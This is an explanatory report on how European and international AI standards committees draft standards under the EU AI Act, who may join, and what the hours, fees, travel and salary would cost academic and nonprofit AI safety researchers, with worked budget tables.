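# Costs and incentives for academic and nonprofit AI safety researchers in standards committees

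## How AI standards are written and who may take part

A technical standard is a document of requirements or guidance that a recognised standards body has approved by consensus. Standards exist for everyday things such as plugs, paper sizes and hard hats, and committees now write them for AI too. AI standards cover subjects such as how a company should manage the risks of an AI system, check it for bias or log its operation. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring it for AI.

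These committees don't pay their experts, most of whom work for companies. The formal rules also allow researchers at universities and nonprofits, including those who work on AI safety, to join. The obstacles are mostly practical: the work takes years and earns little academic credit, and somebody has to cover the fees and travel.

### What a harmonised standard does

Since 1985, EU legislators have put only "essential requirements" into much of their product law and left the technical detail to European standards, as the European Commission explained in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, works the same way. For example, Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools or police software, to run a quality management system, which is a documented set of procedures for designing, checking and monitoring the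 product. The Act leaves the details of what will satisfy an inspector to a standard.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of an EU law and has cited in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, the Commission's question-and-answer page, describes this as a shift in the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the product falls short.

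A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act only on the requirements that standard covers. Each standard is to carry an annex that maps its clauses to articles of the Act, so following the one on quality management creates no presumption about a company's training data or cybersecurity. A company may also prove compliance without using the standard, but it would then have to make the whole argument itself, which is why the wording of a voluntary standard can matter nearly as much as the wording of the law.

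The Commission has requested standards in ten areas: risk management, dataset quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system meets the rules).

### The international committee and the European one

SC 42 (in full, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) is the international AI standards committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up their own AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. JTC 21 received the AI Act request and, according to CEN-CENELEC, has over 300 experts from more than 20 countries in five working groups. In July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and had another 48 in progress, while JTC 21 had published 18 and had 35 in progress,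 according to Luxembourg's standards body (Portail Qualité, *AI ACT and Standardization*, 2026).

The two committees share a good deal of text. Under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, a European standard may refer to an ISO standard, or Europe may adopt the ISO standard whole. Adoption does not make it a harmonised standard, however. In 2023, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its development and use of AI. Europe adopted it, and Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) gives 18 March 2026 as the date of the European edition. But a company that follows this edition has no presumption of conformity. The Commission had found that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and had asked for a new standard, so JTC 21 wrote EN 18286.

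JTC 21 has sometimes chosen to work separately from the international committees. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 declined that year to develop two key AI Act standards jointly with ISO and IEC. The committees are, however, working together on logging. SC 42 leads the drafting of ISO/IEC 24970, Europe processes the same text in parallel, and the Commission may accept it as support for part of Article 12, on record-keeping. Wording that an expert contributes to an SC 42 draft can therefore acquire legal weight in Europe, but only if the Commission approves the resulting standard.

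### One draft from proposal to publication

EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard that has been all the way through the process, so it makes the best example.

A standard starts as a new work item proposal, a short statement of what the document would cover. The proposal goes to national standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France and BSI in the UK, which represent their countries in ISO, IEC, CEN or CENELEC. Some of them consult the public at this point. BSI's AI committee, for instance, invited comments on a JTC 21 proposal in its consultation *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. The Commission's request had already settled the subject of EN 18286. On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the committees, postponed all new AI proposals not directly linked to the request. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*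 (2025) reported that the pause would last until the working groups had dealt with the comments on the requested standards.

A working group drafts the standard, here JTC 21's Working Group 2, on "operational aspects". The convenor chairs the group's meetings and judges when it has reached agreement. The editor compiles the draft, collects comments on it and proposes an answer to each. The other members, ordinary experts, read the drafts, send in comments, preferably with replacement wording, and argue for them at meetings.

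Most of the bargaining takes place during comment resolution. The handling of a JTC 21 draft on logging, transparency and human oversight was fairly typical. In December 2025 the experts received a revised version with the editor's answers to their comments. They had until 4 January to ask for any answer to be reconsidered, and the group discussed those requests on 7 and 9 January, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The editor's answer therefore stands unless an expert challenges it in time. An expert who missed the deadline because of a holiday would probably have had to accept the answer until the next stage.

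When a working group thinks its draft is nearly ready, the wider committee reviews it. In June 2025, JTC 21 held internal ballots on two Working Group 2 drafts, and both drew many comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The Commission also reads the AI Act drafts before they go further.

The draft then goes to public enquiry, in which the national members collect comments in their own countries and vote. Each country's comments and vote are decided by its mirror committee, which is the national standards body's own committee on the subject. The enquiry on EN 18286 closed at the end of January 2026, and the draft failed. Approval depends on the number of national members in favour and the share of population they represent, and ETUC reported that the draft fell short on both. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments. The editor drafted proposed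 resolutions, and the working group scheduled a meeting in London from 2 to 6 March to address requests for reconsideration.

The revised text went to a formal vote, the last stage, at which the national members accept or reject the draft. The vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This time the members approved it. CEN and CENELEC announced the publication at the end of July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Every national member must now adopt the text unchanged as a national standard, which in Germany is DIN EN 18286.

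ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It doesn't require unanimity, so a single expert has no veto. An expert who loses an argument in the working group can try to win over colleagues there or persuade the mirror committee at home to vote no. National votes can block a text, as they did in the failed enquiry, when countries rejected a draft that the committee considered ready.

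The technical boards reduced that second chance in October 2025, when they adopted emergency measures to speed up the AI Act standards. If the enquiry vote is positive, the draft now skips the formal vote and goes straight to publication. Comments from the enquiry are held for the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). EN 18286 got a second round of debate only because it failed the first vote. The boards also asked JTC 21 to give six of its most delayed drafts to a small group of "already-active experts", who would complete the drafting before the working groups made final comments. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, but while they last, they favour people who joined the work early.

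A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and its own request, and then cited it. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after that, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

SC 42 works through similar stages under different names. The letters before a document's number show its stage: NP for a new project, CD for a committee draft, and DIS for a draft international standard, which is close to final. The European equivalent is "prEN", for a draft European standard.

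### The routes in, and who votes

Most researchers join through their national standards body. They join its mirror committee, and the body can then nominate them as experts to a JTC 21 or SC 42 working group. The size and structure of these committees vary by country. Luxembourg has one AI committee, whose 28 delegates have access to both JTC 21 and SC 42. Germany has subdivided the work, and DIN (2026) lists a separate national group that mirrors JTC 21's Working Group 2. CEN and CENELEC have members in the 27 EU states and seven other countries, including the UK, Switzerland and Norway, so a British academic can join through BSI. Some national bodies charge for membership.

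A researcher who joins a national mirror committee has no personal vote at the European or international level. The committee, which usually also includes people from industry, decides how the national standards body votes.

An organisation can also bypass the national bodies and apply to a committee as a liaison organisation. It then sends its own experts, who can comment and attend meetings, but it has no vote. For JTC 21, the applicant needs member organisations in at least four of the countries that belong to CEN and CENELEC, which rules out a university department or a think tank with one office. Research consortia can meet this condition more easily. By February 2026, JTC 21 had admitted COBALT, an EU-funded research project on cybersecurity certification.

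EU law gives a few organisations a stronger position. Annex III of the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation sets the conditions under which European bodies representing consumers, workers, the environment or small firms are entitled to take part in standardisation and receive EU funding for it. Such a body needs mandates from national organisations in at least two-thirds of EU member states, currently 18 countries, and the EU funds one body per category. The four bodies are ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards for small firms.

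Annex III organisations may enter any CEN or CENELEC committee without a country's nomination. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides for committee officers, they are observers in the committee and full experts in its working groups, and they can comment at both the enquiry and the formal vote. Only they may file a favourable or unfavourable opinion that all voters can see while the ballot is open, but this opinion does not count towards the result. ETUC, which contributed part of the slides, rates the right to file one as "nice to have" with "limited teeth" and hardly uses it. To affect a vote, ETUC has to work through the national bodies like everyone else, and it notes that it does not have 34 experts to send to them. The automatic right of entry does not extend to ISO.

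AI safety is not one of the four Annex III categories, so a new safety nonprofit could not simply claim that status. Few such nonprofits could meet the liaison condition either. Their staff can take part through a mirror committee or offer themselves as experts to an organisation that already has a seat. ANEC, for example, had experts working on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

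The Commission has no vote either. It had seven officials registered as observers and counsellors in JTC 21 when it answered the Ombudsman. They attend meetings and explain the law but do not take part in drafting. They have influence mostly because a committee that ignores their advice risks producing a standard that the Commission will not cite.

An independent participant is an academic or nonprofit researcher on a committee who takes no pay from any company that the standard will affect. Independent participants can join through a mirror committee, a liaison organisation or an Annex III body. A dedicated participant is an independent participant who is funded to do standards work as their main job for several years.

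On 7 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation. It would strengthen the duties of European and national standards bodies to ensure that academia, civil society and small firms can participate effectively, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

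### Where the AI Act standards stand

The standards are late. The Commission made its request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, which its research service updated on 21 October 2026. The EU responded by changing the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026 or earlier. For high-risk systems there are now two later dates:

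- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the AI Act lists in its own Annex III, which has no connection with the Annex III organisations
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover

EN 18286 became the first harmonised standard under the Act in October 2026, when the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert lists 14 October as the day the decision took effect. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

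In its October update, the European Parliament's research service described all the other requested standards as still in development. ETUC reported on the progress of several in February 2026, and Portail Qualité listed the main unfinished drafts in July. CEN-CENELEC (2026) has since circulated the risk management draft for comments.

| Draft | Subject | Last reported position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
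| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Out for review and comment |
| prEN 18229 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission in early 2026; in three separate parts by July |
| Originally part 2 of prEN 18229 | Accuracy and robustness | Due to go to the Commission in February |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June |
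| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development in July |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development in July |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, under SC 42's lead | Enquiry until 10 February; in development in July |

CEN and CENELEC adopted their emergency measures with the aim of making the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Several of these drafts will probably miss that date. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a draft whose enquiry starts in December 2026 would be cited just as the first high-risk rules begin to apply.

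None of the ten requested areas is about general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models of OpenAI, Google and their competitors. The AI Act allows for harmonised standards on these models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which offers no presumption of conformity. A safety researcher who joins JTC 21 today to work on the AI Act standards will therefore work on high-risk systems such as hiring software and medical devices, and on frontier models only where a company builds one into a high-risk system.

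## How much time the work takes

Work on one standard takes only a few hours a month, and many researchers could find that time. But the work lasts several years and requires attending nearly every meeting, which is much harder for someone who also has to teach, publish or run a campaign.

### Hours

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed JTC 21 members and civil society groups for *Inclusive AI governance* (2023). Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represents ETUC on JTC 21, estimated that each standard takes two to ten hours a month, including meetings, reading and comments. The early stages are near the bottom of that range and comment resolution is near the top. This is only one person's estimate, and the institute found few people to interview, partly because most JTC 21 experts' names are not public.

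Sixteen JTC 21 experts described heavier workloads in interviews between April and October 2024. They included academics, consumer representatives, public officials and employees of large and small companies. The head of a small company spent 300 hours a year on a single working group, or about a day a week. Others' estimates ranged from two hours a week to a full-time job. In busy periods a working group may meet every week for two hours, sometimes four, and its members also have to read and write between meetings. One expert who tried to follow everything had up to 11 hours of meetings a week across JTC 21 and SC 42, and sometimes attended two meetings at once on two computers.

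These estimates are closer than they look, because a working group handles several standards, and two or three at nearly ten hours a month each take about 300 hours a year. Saint-Aubin also gave his figure before the Commission's request of May 2023, and one of the sixteen said the workload grew after that.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose participants write many of the internet's technical standards, reported similar hours in a 2024 survey of its community. Regular participants spent a median of nine hours a week on the work, compared with two for less regular participants.

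| Commitment | Calculation | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| One standard, lightest case | 2 hours a month for 2 years | 48 |
| One standard, heaviest case | 10 hours a month for 5 years | 600 |
| One working group | 300 hours a year for 3 years | 900 |
| Five standards | 2 to 10 hours a month each for 3 years | 360 to 1,800 |

Nine hundred hours is about half a year of full-time work. The top figure for five standards is about a full year, but that is probably too high because no standard stays in comment resolution for three years. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that an organisation would likely need more than one full-time expert to work on every AI standard relevant to its mission.

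Plenary meetings, where the national delegations make decisions, take additional time. JTC 21 holds one every three or four months, usually for three days, and SC 42 holds two a year of about five days each. Attending all of them would take around 20 working days a year, excluding travel, and most experts don't try. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend SC 42's October 2025 plenary in Sydney in person.

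### Years

A European or international standard generally takes two to five years, and those on new subjects such as AI take closer to five, according to Saint-Aubin and David Filip, another JTC 21 participant whom the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed. One of the experts who spoke in 2024 tells recruits to expect a cycle of at least three years.

The AI Act standards fit this range. EN 18286, the first to be finished, took three years and five months from the Commission's request to its citation. JTC 21 had existed for nearly two years when the request arrived. Some of the slowest work comes before anyone drafts a requirement. One expert recalled that the proposal for the AI trustworthiness framework, now prEN 18229, took two years and produced two paragraphs.

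The work can also finish later than planned. In April 2025, CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that work due that August would run into 2026, and most of it is still unfinished. A researcher who joined in May 2023 on a two-year grant would have run out of money five months before the first AI Act draft reached public enquiry. Even ETUC, which is entitled to EU funding for standards work, considers whether it can afford to take part "over several years" before it joins a committee, according to its part of the CEN-CENELEC slides.

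### Why attendance matters more than hours

Two researchers might each spend 120 hours a year on a standard. One works on it for two and a half hours a week over 48 weeks. The other teaches during term and works on it full time for three weeks in the summer. Only the first is likely to have much influence.

Civil society representatives told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they had to attend all or nearly all of a working group's meetings to keep the credibility they needed to influence it. Saint-Aubin advised starting early, while the stakes are low, because the group will otherwise disregard a newcomer's views when the important decisions come. Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress said that missing a single meeting could leave an inexperienced member unsure what the group was discussing.

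Some national standards bodies formally require attendance at meetings. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC said that national consumer groups had lost their good standing by missing meetings, and that their national standards bodies then disregarded their contributions.

The procedure also puts absent experts at a disadvantage, because an editor's answer to a comment stands unless the expert challenges it in time. A researcher who wrote an excellent comment in August may be too busy marking exams in December to challenge the editor's rejection of it.

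Committees have a reason to prefer regular members. In the 2024 interviews, experts complained that latecomers reopened settled debates without reading the history, so the group had to reach consensus again. Committees would finish even later if they gave every occasional visitor the same weight as a regular member.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also polled a small number of civil society representatives with relevant expertise who took no part in JTC 21. Most were certain that their organisation couldn't spare the time, and none was certain that it could. Time was also the barrier they named most often in answer to an open question. The respondents were judging the whole commitment, so the poll can't show whether fewer hours or looser attendance requirements would have led them to take part.

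One partial solution is for some people to attend the meetings while others comment on documents when they can. ETUC sends its own experts to meetings and emails documents and news to a group of trade unionists, and Towers comments when she has time. A dedicated participant could attend meetings and send documents to AI safety researchers in the same way, as far as the confidentiality rules allow. A specialist in model evaluation who would never join a committee might still be willing to spend an evening on one clause about testing.

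### Learning the procedure

New members also have to learn how the committee works. In September 2025, JTC 21's secretariat told EU governments that many of the committee's experts were new to standards drafting, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

Members have a lot to learn. ISO, IEC, their joint committee and CEN-CENELEC all use somewhat different terms, and members talk in acronyms and document numbers. JTC 21's online platform holds hundreds of barely sorted documents. Voting rules also differ, with one vote per country in the international committee and votes weighted by country in Europe. Even one expert with long experience of CEN-CENELEC admitted to not understanding all of its procedures.

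Standards also have their own style of writing, which sets out requirements without explaining where they came from. A colleague with decades of experience made hundreds of comments on the grammar, typos and format of one expert's early work at ISO. Another expert used to cite sources in proposals, as any academic would, until a colleague warned that opponents would look them up and use any unclear passage against the proposal.

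Some newcomers attend one meeting and never return. None of the sixteen experts estimated how many hours it takes to learn all this, but the learning comes at the start, so someone on a short appointment, such as six months, may leave just as they become useful. ETUC reported that in late 2025 AFNOR was using EU money to prepare training material for current and future JTC 21 members, which should shorten this stage a little.

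### Who can afford to wait

In a committee that works by consensus, a member who dislikes a proposal can keep objecting, and the other side then has to decide how long to go on arguing. Economists call this a war of attrition. Waiting hurts both sides, and whoever gives up first loses.

Farrell and Simcoe (2009) modeled this contest mathematically in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*. Two sponsors each have a proposal and know the quality of only their own. They can't compromise or pay each other. Both would rather have the rival's proposal than no standard, but for any given quality the winner gets a payoff of W and the loser a smaller payoff of L. Farrell and Simcoe define "vested interest", v, as (W − L)/L.

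At every moment, a sponsor weighs what it would lose from further delay against the chance that the rival is about to give up. A sponsor with a better proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer. The better proposal therefore wins, but the wait grows in proportion to v.

Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and both sponsors discount future benefits at a yearly rate r. A sponsor whose proposal has quality q then gives up after (v/r) × ln(1/(1 − q²)) years, where v is the winner's extra gain as a fraction of what the loser gets. If the weaker proposal has a quality of 0.5, r is 10% and the winner gets twice as much as the loser (v = 1), the contest lasts 2.9 years and the delay reduces the standard's value by a quarter. If the winner gets only 20% more than the loser (v = 0.2), the contest lasts seven months and reduces the value by about 6%.

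The argument for waiting is that the better proposal wins, but this assumes that both sides are equally patient. Farrell and Simcoe note that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so a war of attrition may favour large firms' proposals. They mention this in passing and don't derive it from the model.

The same reasoning applies to an academic with 18 months of funding. A company whose salaried expert can stay for five years only needs to wait, and an academic who knows this has little reason to start the fight. Simcoe (2010) writes in a footnote to *Standard Setting Committees* that large differences between the players will presumably lead to a quick win for the one with better technology, more resources or stronger incentives. If he is right, independent participants will often give way early, and the long disputes will mostly be between companies.

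Simcoe also measured delay at the IETF between 1993 and 2003. He compared proposals for official standards with documents that the IETF published through the same process but did not endorse. Nobody had much reason to fight over the second group, so he used the extra time that standards took to estimate the delay due to conflict. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation in a committee added 7.8 days. That participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight more months for a typical standard.

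Simcoe also found that proposals from academic and nonprofit authors took three to six months longer than others, which doesn't fit well with the view that academics give up first. He suggests that these authors are less able, or less willing, to make concessions. A company can offer to license a patent cheaply in return for support, but an academic usually has nothing like that to trade. Academics may also be stubborn. In either case, an independent participant who decides to fight can expect a longer process than a company would face.

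Both works are about technical compatibility, where everyone loses something while there is no standard. The AI Act is different because the missing standards helped postpone its high-risk rules, which benefited any company that wanted more time. Some members therefore had less reason to hurry than the model assumes, though this doesn't prove that any company stalled on purpose.

Farrell and Simcoe also propose having a neutral member break the deadlock. This can produce a better result than either endless waiting or an immediate coin toss, even if that member knows nothing about the quality of the proposals. JTC 21 has no such tie-breaker, and the EU's deadlines passed without forcing a decision.

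### The case for slow procedure

Long-serving industry experts defended the procedure in the 2024 interviews. They argued that committees have refined the rules over many years to keep the work running smoothly, and blamed the problems on people who ignore the rules. One warned that rushing could damage the quality of the standards. JTC 21's secretariat similarly says in its slides for the Council of the EU that building consensus and including different stakeholders takes time but is necessary for good standards.

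The failed enquiry on EN 18286 supports their side. ETUC reported that Working Group 2 had unanimously agreed on that draft, and only the national vote stopped it.

Extra stages also give outsiders more chances to contribute. A safety researcher who can spare only one week a year can use it to comment on a draft during public enquiry, without having attended any meetings.

But the people who defend the procedure have already learned it, and most have employers who pay for the time it takes. Newer members made most of the complaints. The defence is convincing on the need for several rounds of comment and a real vote by the countries, but much less so on the need to spend two years on two paragraphs.

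### The October 2025 measures

JTC 21 was under strain well before CEN and CENELEC adopted their emergency measures. According to ETUC, it issued a policy paper in March 2025 with tips for experts on managing stress from heavy workloads. By September, CEN, CENELEC and the secretariat had shortened some administrative steps, added resources, and asked national bodies to send better comments and support new experts.

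The October package went much further, giving six delayed drafts to a small drafting group and removing the formal vote after a positive enquiry. Some of the strongest objections came from the leaders of several AI standards, who asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus-building process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), which described the chosen drafters as "handpicked experts". The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported that the affected drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias. It also reported that critics believed a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken consensus, and that drafters warned of serious harm to standardisation.

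CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted the Annex III organisations and that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. The Commission also supported the measures. ETUC reported that Commission officials at JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen that November attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. JTC 21's chair, convenors and project leaders drew up a plan for carrying out the measures that took account of the experts' concerns.

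The new arrangement probably means fewer hours for an ordinary member, who now comments only on a nearly finished text. But anyone who wants to shape the text needs a place in the drafting group and has to work at its pace. The measures therefore seem to concentrate the work in the drafting group more than they reduce it. JTC 21's inclusiveness group surveyed members about their time commitments, but ETUC's account of the results gives no hours to check this against.

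The work became intense after the package. JTC 21 put strict time limits on comment resolution. In December 2025, Working Group 2 was finishing its review of more than 400 reconsideration requests on risk management. The cybersecurity drafters were rewriting their whole text and hoped to issue it before Christmas, with comment resolution to follow in January. The committee was also launching ballots on both parts of the trustworthiness framework, while the enquiries on quality management and logging were still open. An expert with a full-time job elsewhere could not have followed all of this properly.

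Some of the work has only been postponed. To finish the risk management standard sooner, Working Group 2 set aside contributions that it now plans to use in a separate catalogue of AI risks. Enquiry comments on drafts that skip the formal vote will also come up again, because JTC 21 will start preparing the next versions immediately after publication, according to CEN-CENELEC. An expert who wants to defend one of those comments will have to stay for another cycle.

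## What it costs in fees, travel and unpaid salary

Standards bodies don't pay their experts, so someone else has to pay for their working hours, their travel and, in some countries, their membership of the national committee. The working hours cost by far the most. Salary will probably make up more than three-quarters of the total cost even for a nonprofit researcher who pays a full membership fee and travels to every plenary.

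Companies can treat standards work as an investment. According to ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), they pay for their experts' hours because a standard can help them compete, while nonprofits have no product sales to recoup the money. Universities pay their academics, but for teaching and research. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025) reports on 2024 interviews with sixteen JTC 21 experts. The academics said they got no extra funding for standards work and first had to convince their university that it was worthwhile, and one expert called the work overtime.

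### Membership fees

Whether civil society groups pay to join a national standards body depends on the country, according to *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024) by ANEC and BEUC, another European consumer organisation. Both organisations want these groups to join free of charge. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), which drew on questionnaires from 35 national standards bodies, names several that charge nothing. Luxembourg's also charges nothing, according to Tantar (2023), the convenor of JTC 21's Working Group 2.

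| Country | National standards body | Who takes part free of charge |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Austrian Standards | Everyone |
| Cyprus | CYS | Everyone |
| Ireland | NSAI | Everyone |
| Luxembourg | ILNAS | Everyone |
| Denmark | Danish Standards | Academics and societal groups, such as consumer organisations |
| France | AFNOR | Academics, societal groups and small firms |

Several other national bodies charge a separate fee for each committee. UNM runs French committees on mechanical engineering, and its *Tarif commissions 2025* (2025) lists pre-tax fees of €1,250 for the committee on gas turbines, €2,815 for one on product specification and €1,875 for many others. An AI committee may cost more or less, but fees of this size would matter to a small nonprofit, especially if it wanted to join two or three committees.

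National bodies get most of their income from experts' annual fees and the sale of standards, as Gornet notes, so they need another source of money to offer free places. In France, Ireland, Cyprus, the Netherlands, Italy, Sweden and Estonia, the government funds participation through the national body. AFNOR tells potential members that their fee pays for guidance through the standards system, and that they can count the cost towards the French research tax credit. Because the credit is for companies, it refunds part of the fee to the organisations best able to afford it.

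The French waiver is less simple than the table suggests. It comes from a 2009 decree, which made participation free for firms with fewer than 250 staff unless they depend for more than 25% on a larger group, as FNTP (2009), the French public works federation, told its members. The decree's full list, which *Règles pour la normalisation française* (2017) reproduces, also includes:

- public teaching institutions and public research bodies
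- representative trade unions
- consumer and environmental associations with national approval
- government ministries

The list of exempt groups clearly covers researchers at public universities, but it doesn't name AI safety nonprofits or private universities. A nonprofit might qualify as a small firm, or AFNOR might treat it as a societal group, but the nonprofit should get written confirmation before it plans on paying nothing. Some of Gornet's interviewees had trouble joining without paying even though they belonged to an exempt group. Others advised finding someone already registered with the same national body who could help with the paperwork.

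In the European Commission's review, 35% of the companies, associations and other participants who answered didn't know of anything their national standards body did to make access easier.

American researchers take part in SC 42 through its US mirror committee, which is the AI committee of INCITS, the US organisation for information technology standards. The European waivers don't apply there, so an American nonprofit should budget for a fee.

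Liaison organisations avoid the national route, but at ISO and IEC they have to apply separately to each committee they want to join, and the committee's national members vote on the application. The rules set no deadline for a decision, so an applicant can miss an important round of comments while it waits. According to ECOS, some committees have turned down ECOS, ETUC and Small Business Standards. These are established organisations with EU funding, so a new safety nonprofit cannot count on quick approval.

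### Travel

Most of the work doesn't require travel. JTC 21's working groups usually meet online, and so do the national committees that Gornet describes, generally once a month. But only 57% of the national bodies in the European Commission's review said they offered online or hybrid access to meetings. In the other countries, a researcher who lives far from the capital may have to travel for national meetings.

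Plenaries are the main reason to travel, and SC 42 holds them all over the world. Europeans who follow SC 42 online save the airfare, but its secretariat is in the US, and some meetings take place very late at night in Europe.

Paying to travel to a meeting doesn't get a researcher much speaking time. Each country sends a head of delegation, usually with two or three other experts. At the opening and closing sessions, those experts may speak only if the head gives them the floor. The national committee has normally agreed its position before the delegation travels.

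The conversations between sessions are harder to replace. One of Gornet's interviewees said that everything is decided at the coffee break and the plenary only confirms it. Another said that people exchanged so many favours that it could be hard to tell why a project had failed. These are the impressions of a few insiders, but they make sense in a committee that works by consensus. An expert who wants to change a clause needs allies from other countries, and can sound out someone from another delegation about a compromise more easily over coffee than in a video call with thirty people.

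Large companies can send several people to meetings. An academic usually goes alone, if at all, and can rarely use university money for the trip. Some get a travel grant from StandICT, an EU-funded programme. A researcher who can afford only one trip a year should probably choose the plenary that falls while the committee is resolving comments on their draft, and do the rest online.

### Three yearly budgets

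Three hypothetical researchers can illustrate the costs: an academic at a French public university who works in JTC 21 and has a fee waiver, a researcher who does the same work for a nonprofit in a European country that charges a fee, and a researcher at an American nonprofit who follows SC 42.

In the low case, each of them works on one standard for 120 hours a year and does everything online. In the high case, each follows a whole working group for 300 hours a year and also attends every plenary in person. The other assumptions are:

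- **Salary:** Including taxes and social contributions, the French academic costs €64,000 a year, the European nonprofit researcher €80,000 and the American €128,000. Each works 1,600 hours a year, so an hour costs €40, €50 or €80.
- **JTC 21 plenaries:** There are four a year, all in Europe. Each trip costs €300 for transport and €200 for each of three nights, and takes four working days including travel.
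- **SC 42 plenaries:** There are two a year, both overseas. Each trip costs €1,500 for flights and €200 for each of five nights, and takes seven working days including travel.
- **Working day:** A day is eight hours, and plenary days come on top of the 300 hours.
- **Fees:** The French academic pays nothing. The other two pay €1,250 in the low case and €2,815 in the high case, which are prices from UNM's list.

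The salaries and travel prices are round guesses, so anyone planning a real budget should use their own figures. The American fee is the weakest assumption because it is taken from a French price.

| Researcher | Salary | Travel | Fee | Total for one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French academic, low | €4,800 | €0 | €0 | €4,800 |
| French academic, high | €17,120 | €3,600 | €0 | €20,720 |
| European nonprofit, low | €6,000 | €0 | €1,250 | €7,250 |
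| European nonprofit, high | €21,400 | €3,600 | €2,815 | €27,815 |
| American nonprofit, low | €9,600 | €0 | €1,250 | €10,850 |
| American nonprofit, high | €32,960 | €5,000 | €2,815 | €40,775 |

Salary makes up at least 77% of the total in every row. In the high case, doubling the American fee would raise the total by only 7%. Even the trips cost more in salary than in tickets and hotels. A JTC 21 plenary costs the European nonprofit €900 in expenses and €1,600 in salary, and an SC 42 plenary costs the American nonprofit €2,500 in expenses and €4,480 in salary.

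The result doesn't depend much on the number of hours. AFNOR tells newcomers that drafting a standard takes one person about a day a month for 18 months, which is less than most JTC 21 experts report. Even at that rate, the European nonprofit would spend €4,800 a year on salary, which is nearly four times the lower fee.

But each researcher has to ask someone for only part of these totals. The French academic's university pays the salary anyway, so in the high case the academic needs to find only €3,600 for travel. The other €17,120 is still a real cost, in papers not written, students not supervised or evenings lost. For the nonprofit researcher who does the work unpaid in the evenings, the high case costs €6,415 in cash, and the fee is 44% of that. People may complain so much about fees and travel because they get invoices for those but not for their hours.

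### Three years of a dedicated participant

A funder has to pay a dedicated participant's whole salary. In the low-cost case, the participant earns the French academic's salary, pays no fee and travels only to JTC 21's plenaries. In the middle case, the participant earns the European nonprofit's salary of €80,000, pays a fee of €2,815 and goes to all six JTC 21 and SC 42 plenaries. The high-cost case has the same fee and travel, but the participant is a senior specialist in Europe who costs €128,000 a year. In the middle and high-cost cases, the host organisation also adds 20% for overheads such as office space and accounting.

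| Yearly cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | €64,000 | €80,000 | €128,000 |
| Travel | €3,600 | €8,600 | €8,600 |
| Fee | €0 | €2,815 | €2,815 |
| Overheads | €0 | €18,283 | €27,883 |
| **Total for one year** | **€67,600** | **€109,698** | **€167,298** |
| **Total for three years** | **€202,800** | **€329,094** | **€501,894** |

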